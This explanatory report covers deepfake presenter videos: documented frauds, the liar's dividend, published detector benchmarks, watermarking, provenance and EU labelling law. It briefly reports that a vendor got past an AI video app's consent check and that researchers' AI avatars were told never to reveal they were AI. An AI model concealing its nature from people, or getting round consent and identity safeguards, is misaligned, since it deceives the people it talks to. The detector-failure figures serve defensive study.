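Fake advertisements usually take small sums from many people. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes how academics were shown promoting supplements on TikTok and Instagram without their knowledge. One of them was David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. Someone had altered footage of his talk at a Public Health England conference so that he appeared to discuss a condition called "thermometer leg".

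Taylor-Robinson learned of the fake in August 2025, when a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. The total loss from a fake like this is hard to establish, because a customer who bought pills may never learn that the doctor didn't recommend them.

The picture probably mattered more here than in the company frauds. Few TikTok viewers would have known Taylor-Robinson's voice, so the copy didn't need to be perfect. The footage showed a real doctor at a real medical conference, which was enough to make the claims seem credible. The makers also didn't need to generate a body, hands or a room, because the conference footage already included them.

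Recognition matters more when the person impersonated is a celebrity. Sumsub (2026), which sells identity checks, describes deepfakes on Instagram in Brazil in which the model Gisele Bündchen appeared to advertise products that did not exist. It gives the case as an example of how such scams can cost millions of dollars. Still photographs of Bündchen with a false quotation might have sold some of the same products, and sales figures can't show how many people bought only because they saw her speak.

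### What the official figures count

Official fraud figures don't show how much money criminals take with fake video, because the published totals combine it with cloned voices and other uses of AI. Stone (2026) reports in *Deepfake Crypto Scams* that the FBI's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for more than $632 million of this.

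The totals for AI-related complaints also depend on whether victims can tell that AI was used. They will be too low if people don't mention AI because they never realised a face was synthetic, and too high if people wrongly blame AI for an ordinary impostor.

The British figures are no more specific. UK Finance, the banking trade association, reports that losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as an executive, more than doubled to £3.3 million in the first half of 2026. That is about 1% of the £316 million that criminals tricked people into sending. The category includes fraud by ordinary email, and UK Finance's total doesn't separate cases that involved AI.

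Totals this small also depend heavily on a few large cases. The $11.6 million that the British technology company allegedly lost is far more than the country's total for that half-year. A handful of successful frauds could therefore double the total, even if the fakes had not improved.

### True recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also help people deny genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. A politician can benefit by persuading enough people that a real recording could be fake. Many viewers may be open to the idea, since participants in the DF26 test called 24% of real clips fake.

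*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested the tactic of dismissing a true report as misinformation. Participants read or watched a report about a real politician who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most then read a made-up response attributed to the politician. One version said that misinformation was everywhere and people could hardly know what was true. Another accused political opponents of a deliberate smear, which might rally the politician's supporters.

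False claims that a scandal was fake raised support for the politician among people of different parties when the report was text, but had little effect when participants saw the scandal on video. Schiff and colleagues concluded that it may be harder to convince people that a genuine video is fake. Williamson reports in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that the false claims protected support better than an apology or silence. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

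In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a different result for video. In an online German-language experiment in early 2024, they showed 182 people genuine footage of slurred speech by one of two American state politicians and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a made-up response, which either called the video a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politician's leadership and how manipulated the video seemed, both from 1 to 7.

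| Average rating | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, Texas politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, Connecticut politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The politicians looked much better after lying than after apologising. But this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms the story about drunkenness and could itself lower the rating. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues had no apology group and compared the false claim with silence. Both results can be right, because calling a genuine video fake might be much better for a politician than apologising but only slightly better than saying nothing.

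Grohmann and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. The leadership rating was 1.22 points higher after the deepfake claim, but a stronger belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of that difference. The rest had some other cause, perhaps the damaging apology.

The apology groups also show that people are uncertain about real video. A rating of 4 meant "undecided", and the Texas politician's genuine video averaged 4.09 even after an apology that acknowledged it. Part of this uncertainty may come from the questionnaire, which defined deepfakes just before asking about manipulation.

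Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because about half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. For their own experiment, Grohmann and colleagues deliberately chose politicians whom Germans were unlikely to know. This reduces the influence of familiarity but makes the test less like an election, in which voters already have opinions about the candidates. Most participants were students, and the final sample was smaller than the 200 the researchers had calculated they needed.

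A clearer test would show the same unfamiliar video to three groups, following it with a false denial for one, an apology for another and no response for the third. It would also question participants again after they learned that an independent check had confirmed the recording was real, because a false denial that works at first may do the politician more harm once people know the truth.

### Is live impersonation routine?

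*Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) reports a claim by Yunus Scheepers of the security company BUI that 62% of organisations worldwide had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. A deepfake attack can also be a cloned voice or a prerecorded clip, and it doesn't have to succeed, so the figure doesn't show that employees regularly meet fake executives on video calls. Scheepers's main example was the 2024 Arup case, in which the police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance.

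The documented cases show that criminals use cloned voices in real calls, sometimes with great success, as in the Fideuram fraud. The American indictment is the strongest evidence that they also imitate executives' faces on video calls, but it is an allegation and leaves open whether the faces were animated live or came from prepared clips. Prosecutors say the men targeted thousands of companies. If so, attempts may be common even though few companies lost money, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts included an imitated face.

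In another case, Stone reports that in October 2024 Hong Kong police broke up a ring that had taken more than $46 million. On video calls, victims saw what appeared to be a woman, but AI had generated her face. The video may well have been generated live, but this deception was much easier than impersonating a victim's boss because the face did not have to resemble anyone the victims knew.

The technology is fast enough for live use. A criminal could also use a face swap instead of an audio-driven avatar, which most people in one study said they had recognised within ten seconds. With a face swap, the human performer can answer questions without waiting for a language model. That would avoid some of the flaws people notice in automated avatars, though the voice and face would still have to be convincing.

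The number of public cases probably understates the true total, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet. The Fideuram fraud began in February 2026, and the company's chairman resigned in March, citing personal reasons, but the theft became public only in September. Other victims may never report what happened, and those who do may not know whether they saw a live face or a recording.

The evidence so far shows that live voice impersonation is an established method of fraud, but not that live video impersonation of a particular person is routine. Live video impersonation could be more common than the public record suggests because of the secrecy around these cases. Police forces could help settle the question by reporting for each case whether the victim saw a face, whether the face answered questions and how investigators know.

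## Checking whether a presenter video is synthetic

A journalist, bank or court usually learns more about a doubtful video by finding out where it came from than by watching it closely, because viewers miss many fakes and reject some real recordings. A sensible order is to trace the source and first upload, look for an independent record of the event, read any provenance data, look and listen for faults, run a detector and finally consult an expert. The first two steps hardly depend on how realistic the video looks, so they should keep working as generators improve.

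What to check also depends on what the checker needs to know. When Zoom's chief executive presented results through an avatar, the statement was genuine even though the picture was synthetic. The actors who played "William" and "Omar" were real people who falsely claimed to be independent commentators. A bank mainly needs to know whether its customer gave the order, and a newspaper mainly needs to know whether the minister said the words.

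### The source and the first upload

The checker searches for earlier copies of the video, usually with still frames, to find the oldest one, and this sometimes settles the question. The fake of David Taylor-Robinson used footage from a medical conference, so anyone who finds the original talk can compare the words. A reverse image search showed that the Wolf News presenters were stock avatars.

Older copies are also better for every later step, because sharing a video usually compresses it again. When Liang and colleagues simulated social sharing of their generated crisis videos, the average share of fakes caught by AI models trained to detect generated video fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. These weren't presenter videos, but the size of the drop is a good reason to ask a sender for the original file.

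An obscure source justifies more checking but doesn't prove that a video is fake. The oldest copy anyone can find may not be the first, and a video sent in a private message leaves no public record. A genuine leak may first appear on an anonymous account.

### An independent record of the event

A public speech normally leaves other evidence, such as footage from a second camera, a transcript, an entry in an official diary and witnesses. A separate recording of the same words from another angle is very strong evidence that the video is genuine. If a video shows a minister speaking to a full hall but nobody else recorded or remembers the speech, the video is probably fake. The lack of other records means very little for a private conversation.

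If the presenter is an unknown expert, the checker can contact the claimed employer and look for publications or a professional registration. These checks can expose an invented presenter without examining the picture, though some real people leave few public traces. They won't identify who made the video.

Asking the person shown is quick and works well for someone like Taylor-Robinson, who had nothing to hide. But a politician in an apparent corruption scandal has a reason to deny the recording whether it is real or fake, so asking them works badly.

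### Provenance data, if the file has any

If a file contains provenance data, the checker can verify the signature and see which camera or program produced the file. A valid record from an avatar service is good evidence that the video is synthetic. A valid record from a camera supports the claim that someone filmed the scene, but it can't show that the caption is accurate or that the speaker is who the uploader says. Missing provenance data doesn't show whether a video is synthetic, because many genuine files have none.

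### Visible and audible faults

It makes sense to check what generators have the most trouble with, which in a presenter video means lips that stay open on a "b" or "p", fingers that merge, hands that touch the face, and objects that change or vanish. In a long recording, the checker can also compare the first minute with the last for drift and watch for repeated gestures. The voice is worth checking separately, since it may sound flat even when the picture is good.

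A ring that jumps to another finger is strong evidence that software generated or altered the picture. Blur and poor synchronisation are much weaker evidence, because a bad connection or heavy compression can cause both. A video without visible faults may still be synthetic, especially if it is short.

Specific cues also go out of date. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) write in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* that people in the first face swaps either didn't blink or blinked at the wrong rate, because the training pictures rarely showed closed eyes. Soon after researchers published a detector based on blinking, newer face swaps blinked.

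### How detectors produce a score

Most detectors are networks that learn from labelled examples of real and fake video. A frame-based detector examines single pictures. Shykula and colleagues, who tested nine detectors on their DF26 collection of silent public-speaking clips, gave each frame-based one 32 evenly spaced frames from every clip and averaged the results:

video score = (score of frame 1 + … + score of frame 32) / 32

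A detector that scores each frame separately and averages the scores can pick up wrong textures or merged fingers, but it can't pick up flicker, because shuffling the frames wouldn't change the average. Averaging also hides brief faults. If three of 32 frames contain an obvious fault and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1, the video's score is only about 0.18.

A temporal detector examines how a video changes over a run of frames. One of the detectors in the test, PwTF-DVD, analyses how quickly individual pixels vary over time. In principle, this lets it use flicker and unnatural movement as evidence, as well as faults within a single frame.

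Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake video a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Using a detector also requires a threshold, the score above which it flags a video as fake. Raising the threshold makes the detector miss more fakes, and lowering it makes the detector flag more real videos. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are the same. A detector with an equal error rate of 10% misses 10% of the fakes and flags 10% of the real videos at that threshold.

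### Nine detectors on newer video

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Shykula and colleagues compared the detectors' results on DF26 with those on CelebDF++, one of the two older-style collections from the test with viewers.

| Detector | Type | AUROC on CelebDF++ | AUROC on DF26 | Equal error rate on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Temporal | 94.3 | 49.8 | 49.9% |
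| PwTF-DVD | Temporal | 92.3 | 63.1 | 41.0% |
| GenD-PE | Frame-based | 89.9 | 69.7 | 35.9% |
| GenD-CLIP | Frame-based | 85.2 | 54.2 | 47.7% |
| GenD-DINO | Frame-based | 82.6 | 54.7 | 47.3% |
| DFD-HR | Frame-based | 81.6 | 63.5 | 40.7% |
| FSFM | Frame-based | 79.6 | 52.6 | 48.1% |
| Effort | Frame-based | 78.7 | 44.0 | 55.7% |
| ForAda | Frame-based | 75.6 | 56.6 | 45.8% |

DFD-FCG was the best detector on the older collection but did no better than guessing on the newer one, DF26. Even the best detector on DF26, GenD-PE, correctly classified only 64.1% of real clips and the same share of fake ones at its equal error rate. Students who viewed clips from DF26 did about as well, with a balanced accuracy of about 64%.

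Detection scores vary widely between generators, which the averages don't show. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text, but only 26.7 on clips from Veo 3.1. A score that far below 50 means the detector usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake one. Reversing its answers would improve the Veo 3.1 score but ruin the Wan 2.2 score, and the person checking a clip rarely knows which generator made it.

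Both temporal detectors did much worse on commercial generators than on open ones. DFD-FCG's AUROC fell from 57.4 to 34.5, and PwTF-DVD's from 70.5 to 48.3. Shykula and colleagues caution that the commercial and open clips also differ in other ways, such as picture quality and later processing.

Croitoru, Hîji and colleagues (2024) had already reported this kind of failure in *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era*, where leading detectors did poorly on fakes from generators missing from their training data.

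### Retraining on one newer generator

Shykula and colleagues also tested whether old training data was the problem. They retrained GenD-PE on official statements from DF26, with fakes from a single open generator that starts from a real first frame. They then tested it on casual talks to camera and studio interviews, the other two kinds of scene, with clips from all the generators. The table shows the AUROC for some of them. The average covers all ten combinations of generator and starting input.

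| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | LTX 2.3, first frame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 67.0 | 82.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 72.3 |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's score to 93 or more on three of the four commercial generators, although it had seen none of their clips. Each training set had only 71 generated clips. The improvement strongly suggests that outdated training data caused much of the failure.

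But the score for Kling 3.0 stayed near 70, and the score for LTX 2.3 clips made from a real first frame fell by almost 20 points. Viewers called those LTX 2.3 clips fake about as often as they called real clips fake. Training on LTX 2.3 lowered the average score and even lowered the score for the same kind of LTX 2.3 clip.

A developer can't tell in advance from this test which generator will make good training data. The next step would be to train on output from several generators at once, which the published comparison doesn't include. The official statements show many of the same politicians repeatedly, so part of the variation may come from a small, narrow training set.

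### What a flag is worth

As with human viewers, most of a detector's flags can be wrong when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 videos are fake, and the detector has GenD-PE's equal error rate of 35.9%. Then

fakes flagged = 10 × 0.641 ≈ 6

real videos flagged = 990 × 0.359 ≈ 355

share of flags that are right = 6.4 / (6.4 + 355.4) ≈ 1.8%

If 1% of videos are fake, someone would have to check about 56 flagged videos to find one fake. The detector would also miss about four in ten fakes, so a low score doesn't show that a video is real. About 0.6% of the videos it passes would still be fake.

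A flag from the detector is more likely to be right when there was already good reason to suspect the video. If half of the videos in a set are fake, 64.1% of the flags are right. The detector therefore belongs after checks of the source and the record of the event, which help establish how suspicious the video is. Even then, 64.1% is far too low for an accusation in print or a finding in court.

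In the first example, a detector that caught six of the ten fakes could flag only about six of the 990 real videos if half of its flags were to be right. That is a false alarm rate of 0.65%. GenD-PE's rate is about 55 times as high.

### Detectors on live avatars

DF26 has no sound and no commercial avatars. Barrington and colleagues tested detectors on audio and on commercial avatars, using their recorded calls between people and AI agents. They separated the person's side of each call from the agent's, then gave the transcripts to text detectors, the voices to audio detectors and the pictures to video detectors. For each kind, the table shows the detector that did best on the HeyGen avatars, with its equal error rate on both companies' avatars.

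| What it examined | Detector | HeyGen | Tavus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Desklib | 8% | 23% |
| Voice | DF-Arena-1B | 23% | 26% |
| Picture | GenConViT-VAE | 33% | 72% |

One text detector identified the agents more reliably than the detectors that used voice or picture, but the other two text detectors did about as well as guessing. It may have helped the first one that the agents spoke 46% more words than the people in almost the same speaking time, without the usual hesitations.

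A text detector also estimates only whether a language model wrote the words. A human actor can read an AI-written script, so a correct flag on the text doesn't show whether the face is real. And if a criminal speaks through a face swap, a person chooses the words, so the transcript may look entirely normal.

The picture detector's 72% for Tavus is worse than guessing. As on DF26, a detector that works on one company's videos can fail on another's.

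The test also shows why a detector can perform worse in everyday use than its equal error rate suggests. Researchers find the threshold for that rate after scoring videos they already know to be real or fake. On the HeyGen calls, DF-Arena-1B had an AUROC of 85 but an accuracy of 60%. Another audio detector had an AUROC of 75 and an accuracy of 50%, probably because at its threshold it gave nearly every recording the same label. Buyers should first test a detector on recordings like those it will classify.

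### Models of how one person moves

A detector built for one particular person compares the movement in a video that appears to show them with genuine footage of them. Because it doesn't look for traces of a generator, it can work on fakes from a generator that nobody has seen before.

The idea that people move in recognisable ways while they speak is older than deepfakes. In *Body Signature Recognition*, Williams, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008) analysed several hours of footage of political leaders, talk-show hosts and comedians. Their software recognised up to 80% of them, depending on how hard the task was.

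Agarwal and colleagues turned the idea into a deepfake detector for five American politicians: Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. For every frame, software measures 16 facial muscle movements, two directions of head rotation, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. For each ten-second clip, it then calculates how every pair of these 20 measures varies together:

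number of pairs = 20 × 19 / 2 = 190

Each pair gets a correlation between −1 and 1. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) gives the example of Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. Smiling and tilting the head up are therefore positively correlated in his genuine clips. A fake can easily break such a pattern, because another performer supplies the expressions or because the new mouth movements don't fit the rest of the face.

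The model learns only from genuine clips and flags as suspicious any clip that differs too much from them. Agarwal and colleagues rejected the simpler method of training it to distinguish Obama from other people, because it would classify almost all deepfakes of Obama as genuine. The amount of usable speech they needed ranged from 2.2 hours for Warren to 12.5 hours for Obama.

According to the review draft of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, the detection model's AUROC for ten-second clips of Obama was 95 against face swaps and 97 against fakes in which another performer controlled his face. It was 83 against lip dubbing, which keeps the original head and eye movements. With the threshold set to let through 1% of lip-dubbed clips, the model accepted 30% of the genuine ones. Judging whole segments instead of ten-second clips raised the AUROC for lip dubbing to 93.

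The team also raised the ten-second figure from 83 to 95 by keeping only the 29 most useful correlations. But they chose those correlations using fake clips, which gave up part of the advantage of learning only from genuine footage.

Later models use more of a speaker's mannerisms. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* adds hand and arm gestures to the 20 facial measures. This seems promising for audio-driven video, because sound determines little of what the hands do. *Watch Those Words* (2021) describes separate models for particular words, since a speaker may repeatedly raise an eyebrow or nod on the same word. The main drawback of comparing facial movements with spoken words, according to *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022), was that it required several hours of video of each person.

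### From hours of footage to one minute

Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, reduce this need by using the kind of model that generates presenters. They trained a diffusion model on 445 hours of video of many people to predict facial expression and jaw movement from speech. They then add a small set of personal settings learned from genuine footage of one person. *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, puts the footage needed at about 60 seconds.

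To check a video, the software measures the facial movement, adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise from the sound. It does this with the personal settings and without them, and calculates

score = error with personal settings / error without them

If the settings for Obama improve the estimate, the score is below 1 and the movement resembles his. Dividing the two errors accounts for some speech being harder to predict. A shouted sentence might give errors of 0.9 and 1.0, and a calm one 0.45 and 0.5, but both score 0.9.

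The method averaged an AUROC of 95.2 on four collections of older deepfakes. The institute's announcement loosely calls this an accuracy. It also reports that the method caught almost 95% of fakes from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, while previous detectors did barely better than chance. Severe compression lowered the AUROC by 2.0 points, compared with 36.7 for another leading detector. The method isn't yet suitable for real-time use.

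The detector in *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) does not need to be trained on the person it protects. Its network learned from interview footage of almost 5,500 other people to produce similar outputs for clips of the same person. To check a new video of a politician, the software compares it with a set of genuine videos of that politician. Affatato and colleagues report better results than two earlier detectors of this kind on every dataset and type of fake they tested.

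They also found that the shape of the face alone gave such detectors almost their full accuracy, and that movement over time added only a little. *Beyond Appearance* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that recognises real people in conversation. The system was 95.7% accurate using the positions of points on the face and body, and 98.0% accurate when motion was added.

When a presenter is generated from a photograph, the photograph gives the generator the person's face shape, so the check has to depend more on movement, which may be the weaker signal. Affatato and colleagues partly address this with a second network that examines only how the lips move, after subtracting their average shape. This network helped most where the description of the whole face worked worst.

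*Talking Motion Signatures for Identity Recognition*, a 2026 study by Ivan Samarskyi and Jan Čech, examines how distinctive a person's movement is by itself. It comes with the *TalkingCelebs Dataset*, which has 50 minutes of speech from each of five public figures, including Obama and Angela Merkel. The test and training clips come from different videos, so software is less likely to succeed by learning the conditions of one recording.

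*Talking motion signature of individuals* (2025), an earlier thesis on the same method, reports that facial movement and head rotation identified the right person 95% of the time among five people, but only 25% of the time among 636. Guessing among 636 people would be right 0.16% of the time, so movement clearly contains information about identity, but many people seem to move in similar ways. Checking a video of a known politician is easier than picking one person out of 636, though a match can't prove who is speaking.

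All these models need genuine reference footage of the person, preferably from a similar setting. Agarwal and colleagues used only formal speeches, addresses and interviews, and left out side-to-side head movement because people turn their heads differently when they speak to one person and to a crowd. A genuine video of someone who is ill or distressed could therefore look suspicious. The method can't help with channels like the German ones, because there is no real person to compare an invented presenter with.

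### Expert examination

An expert can combine evidence that a single score leaves out, such as the file's structure, signs of editing, the room's acoustics, the recording device and other footage of the same person. The expert can also explain their reasoning to a judge or an editor, who can question it. But if only a small, heavily compressed copy survives, it may be impossible to tell whether the video is synthetic.

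Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposedly real witness and penalised its submission. They argue that courts should treat visual evidence as open to challenge and check it using trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance data together.

One experiment used still images of things like damaged cars and spoiled food. The 136 non-expert participants judged 64.8% of the images correctly. Four AI models never called a real photograph fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from one of the best generators. The four models made much the same mistakes as each other, but people mostly made different ones. If this also holds for video, a human reviewer adds more to a detector's result than a second, similar detector does.

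A few weak checks provide only modest evidence when combined, even if their errors are independent. At GenD-PE's equal error rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 0.641 / 0.359, or about 1.8. Three such flags with independent errors would multiply the odds by about 5.7, which raises a 1% chance to only about 5%. Finding the original footage can be enough to settle whether a video is fake, so an expert's report should cover the video's source as well as its appearance.

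### Confirming a live call

Most of these steps take too long for a live call, and the person on the call usually doesn't need them. Someone who receives an unexpected order to send money should end the call and phone the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records, not one from the message or the caller.

Contact with headquarters exposed the Arup fraud. At Fideuram, the supposed lawyer's confirmation call gave no protection because the criminals made it.

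Calling the executive back through a second channel shows whether they really gave the order. This works equally well against an avatar and a human mimic, but it doesn't show whether the video was synthetic. It also fails if the executive is dishonest or criminals control the second channel too. Asking an unexpected question during the video call is a much weaker check, because a live impostor can answer it.

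The call-back rule has to apply to every large payment, including confidential ones, because an employee who must decide whether to doubt the chief executive may well decide not to. The employee doesn't have to make that decision if the bank or the finance department holds the money until someone has called back.

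## Consent, labels and law

Checking a suspicious video is slow, and most viewers will never do it, but others can act sooner. The service that makes the video can refuse to copy someone without their consent and can mark the file as synthetic. The platform can show a label, and a legislature can require any of these steps.

### Consent before copying a person

Kim and Ganapathi wanted the instructor's consent at every stage, and they needed her cooperation for the filming anyway. A service that needs only a photograph or existing footage has to check for consent separately.

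Synthesia and HeyGen have asked customers who want an avatar made from footage to supply a recording of the person shown agreeing to it. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users had to record themselves turning their heads and reading out numbers before the app would put them in videos. Either method is stronger than a tick box, which a customer can tick on anyone's behalf. But a lecturer who agrees to appear in one course hasn't agreed to every script her employer may write later.

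Independent tests of these checks are rare. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported soon after Sora's launch that it had got past the identity check with fakes of well-known people. In March 2025, the American consumer group Consumer Reports examined voice-cloning products from six companies and found that four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Both tests are old for this field and may not describe current products, but the second covers voice cloning, which mattered most in the Fideuram fraud.

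Services also restrict what an avatar may say, but Synthesia's screening didn't stop the Wolf News videos in 2022. Commercial platforms' rules kept Shykula and colleagues from generating official statements there, but they made such clips with open models on their own processors. Because these researchers wanted to obey the platforms' rules, their compliance is weak evidence that the rules would stop anyone else.

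A company that offers video generation as a service can check for consent, review what users make and close their accounts. These controls don't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. The model's licence may forbid impersonation, but to enforce it the developer has to find the person who broke it and go to court.

### What signed provenance data proves

Many companies record provenance with a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The software that makes or edits a video writes a record of what it did. It adds a hash of the video, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a company.

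The check succeeds if two things are true:

hash of the video now = hash in the record

signature matches the record and the signer's public key

Together, these show that the holder of the key signed this record and that nobody has changed the video since, but not that the record is complete or that the speaker is telling the truth.

### How an invisible watermark works

Provenance data accompanies the picture, while a watermark is part of it. In a textbook scheme, the generator makes each pixel very slightly brighter or darker according to a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value at that point and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses roughly cancel. In a marked one, the tiny changes all add up in the same direction:

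strength of the signal = a × √N / σ

Here a is the average change per pixel, N is the number of pixels and σ is the ordinary variation in brightness. Suppose a is half a brightness level out of 255 and σ is 50. A frame of 1280 by 720 has 921,600 pixels, so the signal is 0.5 × 960 / 50 = 9.6 standard deviations above zero. Nobody would see the change, but a signal this strong would almost never arise by chance if the pixels varied independently, which real ones don't quite do. Google's SynthID uses trained networks to add and recognise its marks, but it too spreads weak evidence over the whole picture, which helps the mark survive ordinary compression.

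A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular family of tools generated or altered at least part of the video. It doesn't identify the person who used the tool or show that they meant to deceive anyone.

Each detector recognises only the marks it was built for, so companies benefit from using the same marking scheme. Google has worked with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on this, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

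### Why a missing mark can't clear a video

Suppose that 10% of the videos in some collection are synthetic, that 60% of those have a readable mark and that no genuine video has one. Among the unmarked videos, the synthetic share is

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

A missing mark would then be slightly reassuring, because it would lower the chance of a fake from 10% to about 4%. But the 60% is an average over everyone who makes synthetic video, including companies translating training films. People who want to deceive have good reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. If nearly all of them do, a missing mark makes almost no difference in the cases where viewers most need help.

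Genuine videos often lack provenance data too, because many cameras don't write it and many programs discard it when they save a new copy.

### Labels that viewers never see

A mark helps an ordinary viewer only if the platform reads it and shows a label. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading a Sora video with C2PA data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it did so in the description, which few people open. A test of one video can't give a failure rate, but eight platforms are unlikely to have handled the same file so badly by chance. In the same month, the publication Indicator reported an audit in which several platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. Neither test focused on presenters, and platforms may have improved since the European rules took effect.

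Labels that do appear have a limited effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who had read and believed a warning.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested AI labels on written policy arguments. The labels changed who people thought had written the arguments but not how much the arguments persuaded them. That makes sense, since an argument doesn't get worse when a reader learns that software wrote it.

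A label should help more against an impersonation, which works only if viewers believe the person really said the words, than against an invented expert who offers opinions. Graphika's labelled pundits fit this expectation, since they still attracted comments and questions. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of video directly.

Labelling only some synthetic videos may also do harm, because viewers could reasonably but wrongly take the rest for real. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. However, Meta, quoted by PPC Land, has warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people".

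### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in generated text, pictures, sound and video, and offer a way to detect the mark. Deployers must tell viewers when a video is a deep fake. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July guidelines that deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

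Providers' duty to mark their output and deployers' duty to label deep fakes began on August 2, 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add marks, but gave deployers no extra time. Both duties now apply in full. Jarovsky points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

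Enforcement has barely begun. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the first complete national enforcement body is a Polish office that opened on October 28. It adds that European officials are still drafting the common technical standards, so some companies don't yet know which marks will satisfy a regulator.

The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Read literally, this excludes an invented newsreader. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to people who could plausibly exist, and expressly include realistic AI-generated avatars. The Commission argues from the rule's purpose, since an invented person can deceive viewers as well as a copied one. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.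 Until it does, the duty to label an invented presenter is less certain than the duty to label an impersonation.

The duty to label applies even if the presenter consents and the maker has good intentions. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. A lecture made with LumièreNet would probably need a label for the same reason. A labelled video can still be unlawful, because anyone who depicts an identifiable living person also has to comply with data protection law and with national rights over a person's image and voice.

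### Who escapes the European rules

The largest exception is private use. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exception no longer applies when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation. The German-language expert channels would therefore be exempt if a hobbyist ran them, but covered if they brought in regular advertising income or if a government paid for them. Frühwirth could not establish which was true. Operators outside the EU are also covered if they foresee an audience there, but regulators must identify them before they can fine them.

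Platforms that only carry other people's videos are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to, so a provider's mark can be lost before anyone watches the video even if the provider has complied fully. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deceptive video among the measures they may choose.

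Developers of a complete AI system, such as a downloadable program that generates video, must mark its output even if the system is openly released. Open release exempts only separate components, including models that aren't systems by themselves. A developer who publishes only a model therefore doesn't have to mark its output, but a company that builds a service on it does.

If a live avatar's video isn't recorded and marking it isn't technically feasible, the provider may be able to tell people at the start of the session instead. Article 50 separately requires systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious. The avatars in Barrington and colleagues' experiment were instructed never to mention that they were AI, which would ordinarily break that rule, but the Act excludes systems used solely for research.

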